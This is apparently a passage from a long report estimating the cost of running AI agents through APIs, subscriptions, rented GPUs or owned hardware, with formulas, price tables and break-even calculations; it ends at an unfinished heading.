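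The experiment also shows that an agent can cost more to run than the heavy workload. At the pace each model kept, a full month would have cost about $12,500 on GPT-6.1 Sol and about $800 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Both are around five times the cost of the heavy workload on the same model, because the models worked without a break and used at least ten times as many tokens an hour. Without fast mode, the agents in Steinberger's bill, on which the heavy workload is based, would have cost $3,000 to $3,900 a month each. That is between the heavy workload's cost on GPT-6.1 Sol and its cost on Kimi K3.

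OpenAI's own researchers use far more than this. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, according to the company's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). Thirty such days would come to $72,000, almost the same as the formalisation run. But that covers everything one person used, which could easily include several agents at once. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, $2,400 a day would pay for five heavy agents. OpenAI also doesn't pay list prices for its own models, and people who don't see a bill tend to use more.

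### Why subscriptions are cheaper, and why an agent can't rely on them

Fountoulakis and colleagues pay $1,200 a month for six $200 subscriptions. The 13-hour run cost about $1,300, slightly more than a month of all six subscriptions.

A flat subscription is cheap because sellers set the price for people, who take breaks to read the answers, attend meetings and sleep. Most of them use much less than their plan allows, and their fees help pay for those who use more. Sellers may also accept a loss on some customers to attract others. An agent that works through the night doesn't fit this pricing because it uses everything the plan allows every week.

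In the formalisation experiment, GPT-6.1 Sol ran on a ChatGPT subscription, so the $26.68 is what the work would have cost at API prices, or about $17 an hour. At that rate, a $200 monthly subscription pays for itself after less than 12 hours of such work in a month. Four hours a day would cost about $2,100 a month at API prices, ten times the price of the plan. Running around the clock would cost more than sixty times the price of the plan, and sellers impose usage limits to prevent subscribers from doing this.

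When an agent reaches its subscription limit, it has to stop until the limit resets or switch to paying by the token. A backer who wants it to keep going must therefore budget for the metered price even with a subscription. Fountoulakis and colleagues write that access at subscription prices may not last, and that a project that depends on it could end up paying something closer to the API rate.

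The terms can also change at short notice, as they did for OpenClaw's users in April. The monthly credits that Anthropic introduced in June would run out quickly. A light agent on Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs about $65 a month, so it would use up the smallest credit, $20, in nine days. A steady agent on Fable would use up the largest credit, $200, in four days.

Access to a particular model can also be temporary. According to claudefa.st, an independent guide to Anthropic's products, the November launch offer for Fable 5.2 included Fable models in the Pro plan for one week, and subscribers could use at most half of their weekly limit on them. An agent whose backer set it up on Fable that week would have needed a different model or new funding the week after.

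Metered accounts let the agent run for as long as someone pays, so a fault can run up a large bill before anyone notices. DeepSeek deducts charges from a prepaid balance, which limits the loss to the money in the account. Anthropic bills for actual use each month, so the backer needs to set a spending limit.

### When the model goes away

Paying the full API price doesn't guarantee that the model will stay available. Claudefa.st reports that Anthropic suspended Fable 5, an earlier version, worldwide on 12 June 2026 because of a US export-control order, and restored it on 1 July. An agent that could use only that model would have stopped for almost three weeks.

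More often, the seller replaces one model with another. When DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, it retired V4-Flash and sent requests for the old model to the new one. DeepSeek (2026) also announced that from 14 September it would send requests for V4 Pro, its larger model, to V4.1-Flash. TechNode (2026) reported that these customers would pay the lower Flash prices, which would have made an agent on V4 Pro much cheaper to run. Yotta Labs says that DeepSeek reversed the plan before it took effect.

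Moonshot plans to retire all its K2 models by the end of December 2026. They include Kimi K2.5, which two of the Bau Lab's assistants use. The lab could keep using it through another host or on rented GPUs because its weights are open, whereas customers of a retired closed model have to switch to a different one.

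## What does it cost to host an open-weight model on rented GPUs?

In autumn 2026, one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, rented for about $2.74 an hour, or $1,970 a month. Eight of them cost about $15,800 a month. If only one agent uses the machine, the rent mostly goes towards idle time, but renting can be cheaper than an API if enough agents share the machine.

### Fitting the model into memory

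A GPU needs the model's weights in its own memory to run the model quickly, along with some working data for each context it is processing:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter + memory for the contexts

Developers usually train models with two bytes per parameter, but whoever hosts a model can store each parameter in one byte or even half a byte. This is called quantisation, and it saves memory but may make the model's answers slightly worse.

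| Weights in GB | 2 bytes | 1 byte | ½ byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 27 billion | 54 | 27 | 14 |
| 119 billion | 238 | 119 | 60 |
| 685 billion | 1,370 | 685 | 343 |

An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 27-billion-parameter model would fit on one at two bytes per parameter, with 26 GB left for contexts. The 119-billion-parameter model in the table is Leanstral-1.5, which writes mathematical proofs. For *AIPROVER*, Jana, Hoang and colleagues (2026) ran it on two H100s, which have 160 GB in total. It would not have fit at two bytes per parameter, so they presumably stored it at one byte or less.

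The last row is an older Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2. At one byte per parameter it needs 685 GB, slightly more than the 640 GB on eight H100s. A backer could store it at half a byte per parameter, which would leave almost 300 GB free on the H100s, or rent GPUs with more memory. Eight H200s have about 1,120 GB, and eight B200s, from Nvidia's next generation, have about 1,430 GB. The Bau Lab's Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion parameters, would just about fit on eight H100s at half a byte each.

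Many large models use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Leanstral-1.5 uses about 6 billion of its 119 billion, which makes it much faster than a model of the same size that uses all of them. But it needs just as much memory, because the next token may require different parameters.

Contexts take up a lot of memory. For every token in the context, the server stores the results of earlier calculations, the same ones that caching reuses. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, has 36 layers, and each layer stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, that is about 147 KB per token. A heavy agent's context of 80,000 tokens takes up nearly 12 GB, compared with 16 GB for the whole model. An 80 GB GPU would have room for the weights and five such contexts, or eight of the steady agent's. Some larger models compress the stored results, so they don't necessarily need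 more memory per token than a small model.

### What GPUs rent for

H100 rental prices vary. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, based on 36 listings from 34 providers. The index covers "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in GPUs, and gives more weight to large deals. Large customers can usually negotiate, so someone renting one GPU for an agent should probably budget for the advertised price. The difference between the two figures is only a rough measure of the discount, because they come from different data and slightly different dates.

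The biggest clouds charge much more. Jana and colleagues give Amazon's September list price for a machine with eight H100s as $55.04 an hour, or $6.88 per GPU. That is two and a half times the price in the transaction index. Companies often pay it because their data and other software are already on Amazon's cloud, but that reason doesn't apply to a backer who only needs a GPU.

Online marketplaces are among the cheaper places to rent GPUs. overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* collects daily prices from two of them, RunPod and Vast.ai. On 14 November, the cheapest H100 of the type used in large servers cost $2.14 an hour, and a typical one cost $2.84. Prices can change quickly. The cheapest listing for one version of the A100, an older Nvidia GPU, nearly doubled that week, to $0.53 an hour. Some sellers offer spot capacity, which costs less because the owner can take the machine back at short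 notice. If that happens, the agent stops until its backer finds another GPU, but it keeps its files if the backer has stored a copy elsewhere.

A long contract protects against this, but it doesn't always save money. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported price data from the firm Silicon Data showing that long contracts could cost more than renting by the hour. Some companies were so worried about running out of computing capacity that they paid extra to reserve it. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes large groups of GPUs as hard to rent.

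Estimates for the newer B200 vary even more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts its implied rental price at $9.52 an hour on 28 November, compared with $2.95 for the H100. A Ukrainian report, Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives figures from two other data providers a few days later: $8.92 from Ornn and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis. On the marketplaces, the cheapest B200 cost $5.98 and a typical one $11.26. The data providers may be measuring different things. For example, SemiAnalysis combines market prices with a contract survey for the H100, but has no such survey for other GPUs (*GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*).

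| Machine and price | Per GPU-hour | Per month | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100, completed deals | $2.74 | $1,973 | $24,002 |
| One H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $2,542 | $30,923 |
| One H100, Amazon | $6.88 | $4,954 | $60,269 |
| Eight H100s, completed deals | $2.74 | $15,782 | $192,019 |
| Eight H100s, Amazon | $6.88 | $39,629 | $482,150 |
| Eight B200s, implied price | $9.52 | $54,835 | $667,162 |

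At SemiAnalysis' price of $6.62 an hour, the eight B200s would cost about $38,100 a month instead of $54,800. A backer who mainly needs memory may do better with AMD's MI300X, which has 192 GB and which RunPod listed at $2.39 an hour. Eight would cost about $13,800 a month, less than eight H100s, and have more than twice as much memory. But when Artificial Analysis tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in June, the software for running it on AMD chips was still at an early stage, so the cheaper chips may do less work per hour.

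A small model can run on much cheaper hardware. A typical RTX 3090, a 24 GB graphics card made for gamers, cost about $0.20 an hour on the marketplaces, or $141 a month. It could hold an 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter, with enough memory left for two of the light agent's contexts.

### Paying for an idle machine

The heavy agent produces 2 million output tokens a day, an average of 23 a second. The steady agent averages about four a second, and the light agent produces one token every three or four seconds. A server can produce far more tokens than any one of these agents needs because it can work on many contexts at once.

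A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the GPU has to read the weights it needs from memory. Reading them takes longer than the calculations for a single token, so the GPU can use the same read to calculate the next token for dozens of other contexts too. This is called batching. As the batch grows, the server slows down a little for each user, but its total output rises steeply.

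In *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*, Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) show how much a cost estimate can depend on batching. They trained small models to follow fixed customer-service procedures, such as handling an insurance claim, and priced one of them, Qwen3-8B, on a single A100 at $2.50 an hour. Published benchmarks suggest that an A100 running a model of this size with 64 requests in the batch can process about 15,000 input tokens or produce about 3,000 output tokens a second. Dividing the rent by these speeds gives about $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.23 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used for comparison, cost $3 and $15, roughly 65 times as much.

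These costs apply only to a GPU that is always full. In the paper's tests, the small model took an average of 29.5 seconds to handle a conversation about a problem with the video-call program Zoom. If the GPU handled one such conversation at a time and started the next immediately, each would cost about 2 cents in rent. The paper's figure is $0.0003, nearly 70 times less. Two cents is still only a fifth of the 10 cents that Claude cost per conversation, but the rent per conversation would be that low only if customers were always waiting, day and night.

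A support desk has quiet hours, but the A100 costs $1,800 a month whether or not anyone is using it. At 10 cents a conversation, a company would need about 17,500 conversations a month, or 580 a day, before renting became cheaper than paying for Claude. Dennis and colleagues say that their approach pays for itself within 500 conversations, but they count only the one-time cost of training the model, which they put at $50 to $80, and assume that the company doesn't pay for the GPU while it is idle.

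A company that sells tokens through an API can keep its machines much busier than someone with one agent can, because its customers send requests at different times. It still has quiet hours, which DeepSeek's off-peak prices presumably help to fill. Renting eight H100s for a single heavy agent would cost nearly four times as much as making the same calls at Kimi K3's API prices. It would cost 20 times as much for a steady agent and more than 160 times as much for a light one.

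Extra copies of the agent are almost free until the machine reaches capacity. A backer who has rented eight H100s for one heavy agent can add nine more agents without paying more rent, which cuts the monthly cost per agent from $15,800 to $1,580. Copies that share the same instructions also save memory, because the server can store the results for the shared text once. On an API, ten agents cost ten times as much as one. A backer who rents by the month therefore has a reason to run more agents than they first intended.

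### When renting beats the API

The number of agents needed to justify the rent is:

agents needed = monthly rent ÷ monthly API bill for one agent

| Agents needed to match the API | Eight H100s | Eight B200s |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy agents, at Kimi K3's prices | 4 | 13 |
| Steady agents, at Kimi K3's prices | 21 | 71 |
| Heavy agents, at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prices | 92 | 320 |
| Steady agents, at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prices | 510 | 1,770 |

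The table compares only prices and assumes that the model fits on the server and that the server can keep up. For 13 heavy agents, the server would have to produce about 300 output tokens and process 3,000 new input tokens a second, assuming that 90% of the input comes from the cache. Eight B200s can probably do that easily. For 320 heavy agents, it would need to handle about 7,400 output tokens and 74,000 new input tokens a second, which is much harder. A model as cheap as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash may also run on fewer GPUs, which would lower the number of agents needed.

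Based on throughput figures from Dennis and colleagues, a steady agent with 90% of its input cached needs about two hours a month on one A100 for input and one hour for output. A month has 720 hours, so the GPU could in theory serve 240 such agents. It would need to serve only about 58 to match DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prices.

Memory makes it hard to serve 58 steady agents on one GPU. With Qwen3-8B, their contexts would take up about 430 GB, and the GPU has about 64 GB free. The server would have to keep most of the contexts in ordinary memory and move each one back to the GPU when its agent makes a call. If it discarded them and processed the text again each time, every agent would need 21 hours of GPU time a month, and the GPU could serve only 34 agents. Even with the contexts saved, only eight fit on the GPU at once, compared with 64 requests in the benchmark. The GPU would then produce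 well below 3,000 tokens a second, so 58 steady agents may be too many.

An 8-billion-parameter model is also almost certainly less capable than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Renting a GPU for a small model is therefore a poor way to save money compared with the cheapest APIs, but it can be a very good way compared with a more expensive API. At Kimi K3's prices, three steady agents would cost more than renting the A100, which can easily serve all three. The backer has to be sure that the small model can do the job. In tests by Dennis and colleagues, trained 8-billion-parameter models reached 87% to 98% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's score, but on narrow procedures that they had learned in advance.

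Any break-even point will soon be out of date. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that GPU rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026.

### How many agents fit on a server

Two benchmarks measure how many agents a server can handle. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes one that replays recorded coding sessions and keeps adding simulated agents until the server becomes too slow. For DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the lowest of three service levels requires 20 output tokens a second and a wait of no more than ten seconds for the first token. The highest requires 180 tokens a second and a wait of no more than three seconds. (The server has to reach the speed target on three quarters of requests and the waiting target on 95%.)

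The heavy agent makes a call about every 35 seconds. At 20 tokens a second, it would take 40 seconds to produce the 800 tokens for each call, so it would fall behind even with no wait. At the middle level, with 60 tokens a second and a wait of up to five seconds, each call takes up to about 18 seconds, so the agent is busy at most just over half the time.

The slower agents can share a server. At the lowest level, a steady agent's call takes up to 35 seconds, and then the agent is idle for 85. The benchmark's simulated agents hardly pause between calls, because their tools typically take about a second. A server that can handle ten simulated agents at that level might therefore handle about 30 steady agents, or 500 light ones. In practice it would handle fewer, because calls don't arrive at even intervals and the contexts of idle agents must still be stored.

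Context length also affects the cost. The simulated requests average about 27,000 input tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, a third of what the heavy agent sends. Requests in the other benchmark, AgentX, are much longer. The median request has 142,016 input tokens and 444 output tokens, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*. AgentX is based on 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose users agreed to share the size and timing of their requests. A backer planning for heavy agents could use the two benchmarks as rough upper and lower estimates, as long as the model and hardware are the same.

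In 44% of the AgentX sessions, the main agent started helper agents that worked in parallel. SemiAnalysis notes that a test with 50 agents can therefore put more than 50 requests on the server at once. On a rented server, the helpers slow down every agent sharing it rather than increasing the bill as they would on an API.

The number of agents a GPU can serve depends on how long the backer is willing to wait, so neither benchmark gives a single figure. Adding agents raises the server's total output until memory runs out or requests start to queue, but it also slows the responses each agent gets. An agent that works overnight can tolerate slower responses better than one that talks to customers.

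The server's software also makes a large difference to how many agents the GPUs can serve. In the June tests, Artificial Analysis found that results depended significantly on the settings, and that set-ups for V4 Pro were improving almost daily. Nvidia's engineers had tuned some of the systems. A backer who installs a standard program and leaves it alone will probably fit fewer agents on the same GPUs. Someone also has to restart the server when it crashes, which an API provider does for its customers.

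### Three days on two H100s

Jana and colleagues report the GPU time for a real job on the kind of hardware people rent. Their agent, AIProver, translates theorems and proofs from ordinary mathematical language into Lean. They trained Leanstral-1.5 for this task and gave the agent 771 problems, with four attempts at each. They reserved two H100s for three days, or 144 GPU-hours, for these 3,084 attempts.

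The hours came from a shared academic cluster that doesn't charge in dollars, so the researchers valued them at Amazon's list price, for a total of $990.72, or $0.32 per attempt. At $2.74 an hour, they would cost $395, or $0.13 per attempt. Running the two GPUs all month would cost about $9,900 at Amazon's price and $3,950 at the lower one.

AIProver solved 36.7% of the problems within four attempts. OpenAI's Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34.1% and cost about $0.53 per attempt in tokens. Claude Code, using Claude Opus 5, solved 41.9% at about $0.81 per attempt. Excluding its training cost, AIProver did slightly better than Codex for less money.

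The reservation cost the same however many attempts the researchers made, so the saving depended on making many. At Amazon's price, AIProver was cheaper per attempt than Codex only if they made more than about 1,860 attempts in the three days, and cheaper than Claude Code only above about 1,220. With 500 attempts, each would have cost nearly $2. At $2.74 an hour, about 740 attempts would have been enough to make AIProver cheaper than Codex.

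The researchers also had Claude Code plan the work and hand the Lean parts to AIProver, which raised the success rate from 41.9% to 79.8%. Each attempt then cost $1.55, including the same $0.32 for the GPUs. An agent's backer could similarly send routine calls to a rented GPU and difficult ones to an API, but would still need enough routine calls to keep the GPU busy.

### Renting by the hour

A backer with only one agent can also reduce idle time by renting for fewer hours. If the light agent made its 48 calls one after another, at up to 35 seconds each, it would finish in under half an hour. At $2.74 an hour, renting one H100 for an hour a day costs about $82 a month. Renting eight for an hour a day costs about $660 a month, compared with $15,800 for renting all eight continuously.

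That is still more than an API would cost. The light agent costs $97 a month on Kimi K3 and $6 on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, even if it spreads its calls over the day. The backer would also have to load the model every morning. At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3.2's weights take about five minutes to download over a 10-gigabit connection, and the backer pays the full GPU rate during the download. GPUs might also be unavailable on some mornings.

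## What does it cost to run the agent on hardware the backer owns?

In late 2026, a PC with a top gaming GPU can run a steady agent on a small open-weight model. The PC costs about $8,600, plus up to $37 a month for electricity. With the purchase price spread over three years, the total is up to $276 a month. The same agent would cost about $31 a month on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash through an API. For one agent, owning the hardware is therefore much more expensive than using that API, although it is cheaper than using more expensive APIs or renting hardware.

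The formula for a machine the backer owns is:

monthly cost = purchase price ÷ months of use + average watts × 720 hours ÷ 1,000 × price per kWh

A machine that draws 300 watts on average uses 216 kWh a month. At 17 cents per kWh, roughly what American households pay, that costs about $37. German households pay more than twice that rate.

### Three machines

| | PC with one RTX 5090 | Ryzen AI Halo | Workstation with four RTX Pro 6000s |
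|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for the model | 32 GB | up to 192 GB | 384 GB |
| Purchase price | $8,600 | $7,299 | $74,000 |
| Average draw | 300 W | 130 W | 1,500 W |
| Purchase, per month over three years | $239 | $203 | $2,056 |
| Electricity per month | $37 | $16 | $184 |
| Total per month (per year) | $276 ($3,313) | $219 ($2,627) | $2,239 ($26,900) |

The RTX 5090, Nvidia's best gaming GPU, started at $6,599 on 15 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. The table allows $2,000 for the rest of the PC.

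AMD's Ryzen AI Halo is a small desktop computer whose processor and graphics chip share one pool of memory, so an AI model can use most of it. *AMD Ryzen AI Halo Now Packs Ryzen AI Max+ Pro 495* (Lilly, 2026) lists a starting price of $7,299 with 192 GB. Apple's Mac Studio shares memory in the same way. The version with Apple's M5 Ultra chip starts at $5,499 with 96 GB, and 256 GB costs another $4,000, according to announcements and comments collected in *Mac Studio 2026* (Tsai, 2026). The one tested in *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* (Dent, 2026) cost $11,299.

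The RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 GB of memory, cost $16,000 in August, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia raises RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell price to a staggering $16,000*. The table includes an allowance of $10,000 for the computer that holds the four cards. At full power the cards draw about 2,400 watts, more than an ordinary American wall socket can supply, so the owner would need a special circuit or have to limit the cards' power. By contrast, Apple showed reporters four Mac Studios running from one socket.

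Three years is a guess at how long the machine will be useful. The PC costs $395 a month if it lasts two years and $180 if it lasts five. The formula also leaves out repairs, which could be expensive if a card fails after its warranty ends.

### What a home machine can keep up with

Memory limits which models the owner can run. The RTX 5090 can hold a 27-billion-parameter model only if the owner compresses the weights. A machine with 192 GB of memory can hold a 119-billion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with 73 GB left for contexts and other software.

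Memory bandwidth, the speed at which the chip can read its memory, limits how fast the model writes, because every new token requires another read of the weights:

maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ gigabytes read per token

The RTX 4090, the previous top gaming card, reads about 1,000 GB a second from its memory. A compressed 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 17 GB, all of which must be read for each token, so the card can generate at most about 60 tokens a second for one agent. The blog Intelligibberish (2026) reports 30 to 40 for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. These round numbers from a blog are weak evidence, but they are believable at half to two thirds of the theoretical maximum.

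The blog also lists Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It generates 100 to 120 tokens a second on the same card. It scores slightly lower, 73.4% compared with 77.2%, on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs.

If speed rises and falls with bandwidth, these figures give rough estimates for other machines.

| Tokens written per second | Bandwidth (GB per second) | Qwen 3.6 27B | Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B |
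|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (reported) | 1,008 | 30–40 | 100–120 |
| RTX 5090 (estimated) | 1,792 | 53–71 | 178–213 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (estimated) | 273 | 8–11 | 27–33 |

The DGX Spark is Nvidia's small desktop with shared memory, and the first Ryzen AI Halo had similar bandwidth. The steady agent needs an average of 4 output tokens a second, and every machine in the table can manage that with either model. The heavy agent needs 23, and the larger-memory desktops are too slow for that with the 27-billion-parameter model. Tsai's page also quotes an estimate of about 17 tokens a second for an earlier 35B-A3B model on a basic Mac mini with 16 GB. That would be enough for a steady agent if the machine could also read its input in time.

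How fast the agent reads new context depends mostly on processing power, because the chip can work on many input tokens at once. Each token takes about two calculations per parameter, or 54 billion for a 27-billion-parameter model. If an RTX 5090 sustains 100 trillion calculations a second, about half its theoretical maximum, it reads roughly 1,850 tokens a second. A shared-memory desktop with a fifth of that processing power reads about 370.

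A machine has to finish processing its input before it can start generating output, so the two times add up. Both machines seem fast enough for the input alone, which averages 42 new tokens a second for the steady agent and 231 for the heavy agent.

| Seconds per call, 27-billion-parameter model | Steady | Heavy |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | 120 | 35 |
| RTX 5090 | 11 | 18 |
| Shared-memory desktop | 69 | 111 |

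These times assume that the machine has kept the results for the 90% of the context that repeats, as an API's cache does. If it has to read everything again, the RTX 5090 still finishes a steady call in about 35 seconds, but a heavy call takes 57 seconds and the agent falls behind. The desktop would need more than three minutes for a steady call. A cache failure at home therefore slows the agent rather than adding to the backer's bill, as it would on an API. But a home cache doesn't expire after five minutes, so a light agent can keep its standing files in memory all day.

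Real speeds will probably be lower, because the chip also has to read the stored context for every token it writes. Models that write out their reasoning before answering take even longer, because they write more tokens. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Qwen3.5 27B used a quarter as many tokens on its tests with reasoning turned off, and scored 37 instead of 42. At 60 tokens a second, four times the output would lengthen a heavy call on the RTX 5090 from 18 seconds to 58. The owner of a slow machine might turn reasoning off and accept the lower score.

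The Mac Studio may avoid some of these limits. Tom's Hardware's *Apple Mac Studio (M5 Ultra) review* found that it runs local models faster than a DGX Spark does.

### Compressing the weights

Willison (2026) reports that the Qwen3.6-27B model takes up 55.6 GB at the usual 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter and 16.8 GB in a popular "4-bit" version. The smaller file averages nearly 5 bits per parameter because its format keeps some weights at higher precision.

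The compressed version takes up 70% less memory, so it fits on a gaming card instead of needing a workstation card. It also generates text up to three times as fast. Willison ran it with a context limit of 65,536 tokens, which would be enough for the steady agent's 50,000 but not the heavy agent's 80,000. The model can handle much longer contexts if the machine has enough memory.

Compression rounds each weight to one of fewer values, so the model's calculations become less exact. At 8 bits the answers usually change very little, and at 4 bits the loss of quality is usually small but noticeable on some tasks. Below 4 bits, quality tends to drop quickly. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits is normally better than a smaller one at 16 bits, which is why most people with one GPU choose 4.

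Compressing the model may harm an agent's work more than a chatbot's, because a mistake early in a job can spoil later steps. Suppose compression raises the chance of a serious mistake from 1% to 2% per call. The chance of making a hundred calls without a serious mistake then falls from 37% to 13%. Agents can often notice and correct mistakes, so the real effect would be smaller, but a short test of single questions could miss it. Published scores also usually come from less compressed versions than the one a person runs at home.

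### How far behind is a model that fits on one GPU?

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on one gaming GPU matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier.

Epoch first worked out the largest model that would fit on each card at 4 bits with a context of 8,000 tokens. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. It then collected the scores of the best open models within those limits, fitted a straight line to them over time, and did the same for the best models of any size. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

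| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (people's preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

EXAONE 4.0 32B, a downloadable model from the Korean company LG, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025. OpenAI's o1, which was not downloadable, had scored 75% in December 2024.

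The three shorter lags are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index included the other two tests. Epoch also warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. The 12-month lag on LM Arena is consistent with this, since its users ask their own questions.

The 8,000-token context is a bigger problem for agents. Epoch allowed 6.6 GiB for it, and at that rate the steady agent's 50,000 tokens would need about 40 GiB, more than the card's total memory. Newer models store their contexts more compactly, as Willison's 65,536-token setting suggests, but in 2025 many of the models Epoch counted could not have run a steady agent on that card.

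Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's work on the subject, doesn't update the consumer-GPU figure, but it includes newer results for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index. In October the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months. A model that fits on a gaming card can't be ahead of the best open-weight model, so it must lag at least as far behind.

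Evidence from 2026 suggests that small models still trail the leading ones by less than a year on general tests. In April, Artificial Analysis wrote that Qwen3.5 27B and similar models, even without reasoning, matched the scores of leading reasoning models from less than a year before. In August, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the new model had the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. It was one point behind a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters, about 63 times as many. These are single comparisons on one index, and they don't measure how well a compressed copy does an agent's work.

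### Memory prices and the cost of the hardware

The RTX 5090 in Epoch's finding cost less than $2,500. The price had risen to $5,090 by 1 September 2026, according to TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090*, and to $6,599 by mid-November. The models that fit on the card had improved a great deal in fifteen months, but the card cost more than two and a half times as much.

The main reason for the price increases is a shortage of memory chips, which AI data centres buy in huge quantities. TechSpot blames the shortage for several increases in the price of the RTX Pro 6000. It also affects computers with large shared memory, since people buy them for that memory.

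| | Earlier price | Later price |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia DGX Spark | $4,679 with 128 GB (June 2026) | $4,999 with 64 GB (October 2026) |
| AMD Ryzen AI Halo | $3,999 with 128 GB (June 2026) | $7,299 with 192 GB (October 2026) |
| Apple Mac Studio, cheapest model | about $2,000 (previous version) | $2,499 (August 2026) |

The DGX Spark cost $4,679 in June (Mujtaba, 2026, *AMD Tackles NVIDIA's $4679 DGX Spark AI PC*). Nvidia later halved the memory to 64 GB to offer a more affordable version (Funk, 2026, *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*). The smaller version still cost more than the full one had four months earlier (Kampman, 2026, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*), so the price per gigabyte of memory more than doubled.

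The price comparison for the Ryzen AI Halo is less direct because the later version also has a newer processor. Khullar (2026) reported the Halo's launch price in *AMD challenges Nvidia's DGX Spark with $3,999 Ryzen AI Halo*. Stout reported in *Mac Studio M5 Max, M5 Ultra* that the Mac Studio's price rose by 25%.

TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices rose 35% overall in the three months to October. It tracks the cheapest card of each type in stock in ten countries, so many buyers pay more than the prices it tracks. In early November, Leong's *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month* (2026) passed on reports from Nvidia's suppliers of further increases, including about $500 for some versions of the RTX 5090.

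Rising prices help people who already own the hardware. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 for $2,500 in August 2025 and used it for fifteen months could probably have sold it for more than it cost. The formula for monthly cost should therefore subtract the resale value from the purchase price. But a card bought at $6,599 could lose most of its value if the shortage ends.

### When owning pays

A steady agent would keep the RTX 5090 busy only about a tenth of the time. If the PC draws 80 watts when idle and 600 when busy, it averages about 130 watts, and the electricity costs $16 a month instead of $37. The agent would cost $15 a month more on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, so an $8,600 PC would take almost 50 years to pay for itself. Someone who already owns a suitable gaming PC would save that $15 from the first month.

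The PC compares better with the API when several agents share it. Nine steady agents would cost about $280 a month on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, roughly the same as the PC including $37 for electricity. At 11 seconds a call, the card could just about serve all nine, if it could move their contexts in and out of its memory quickly enough. The PC would therefore have to be busy almost all the time to match the API on cost.

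Running one steady agent on Kimi K3 costs $778 a month, so the PC pays for itself in about a year if the smaller model can do the work.

Owning can also be cheaper than renting. Five H100s have about as much memory as the four-card workstation and read it nearly twice as fast, but they rent for about $9,900 a month. At that price, the workstation would pay for itself in under eight months if the backer needed it all the time.

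AMD says its hardware pays for itself sooner. Its marketing article *Agent Computers* (May 2026) estimates that a Ryzen AI Halo can process about 6 million tokens a day, uses $16.20 of electricity a month and saves up to $750 a month compared with Claude Sonnet 4.5. On those assumptions, the machine breaks even in about the sixth month.

AMD's arithmetic is correct, since a net saving of $734 a month pays for the machine in five and a half months at the June price of $3,999. The $750 implies that about a tenth of the tokens are output, which is close to the steady agent's ratio if cached tokens are excluded. Six million such tokens a day would be enough for one and a half steady agents. Those tokens would cost nearly $1,200 a month at Sonnet 4.5's prices, even with caching, so AMD doesn't exaggerate the saving on that point.

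The choice of comparison model matters much more. AMD compares Qwen 3.6 35B, a model small enough to run on a desktop, with Sonnet 4.5, which was over a year old by late 2026. Running one and a half steady agents on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash instead costs about $47 a month. Compared with that, the Halo would save $31 a month and take nearly 11 years to break even at $3,999, or almost 20 years at the larger version's price of $7,299.

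AMD also assumes that the machine works all day. If the agent had half as much to do, the break-even point against Sonnet 4.5 would move from the sixth month to the twelfth. Six million tokens a day is about 69 a second, while a heavy agent needs 254. AMD's faster example, a desktop with its Radeon AI PRO R9700 card, reaches 208 tokens a second.

### Paying once

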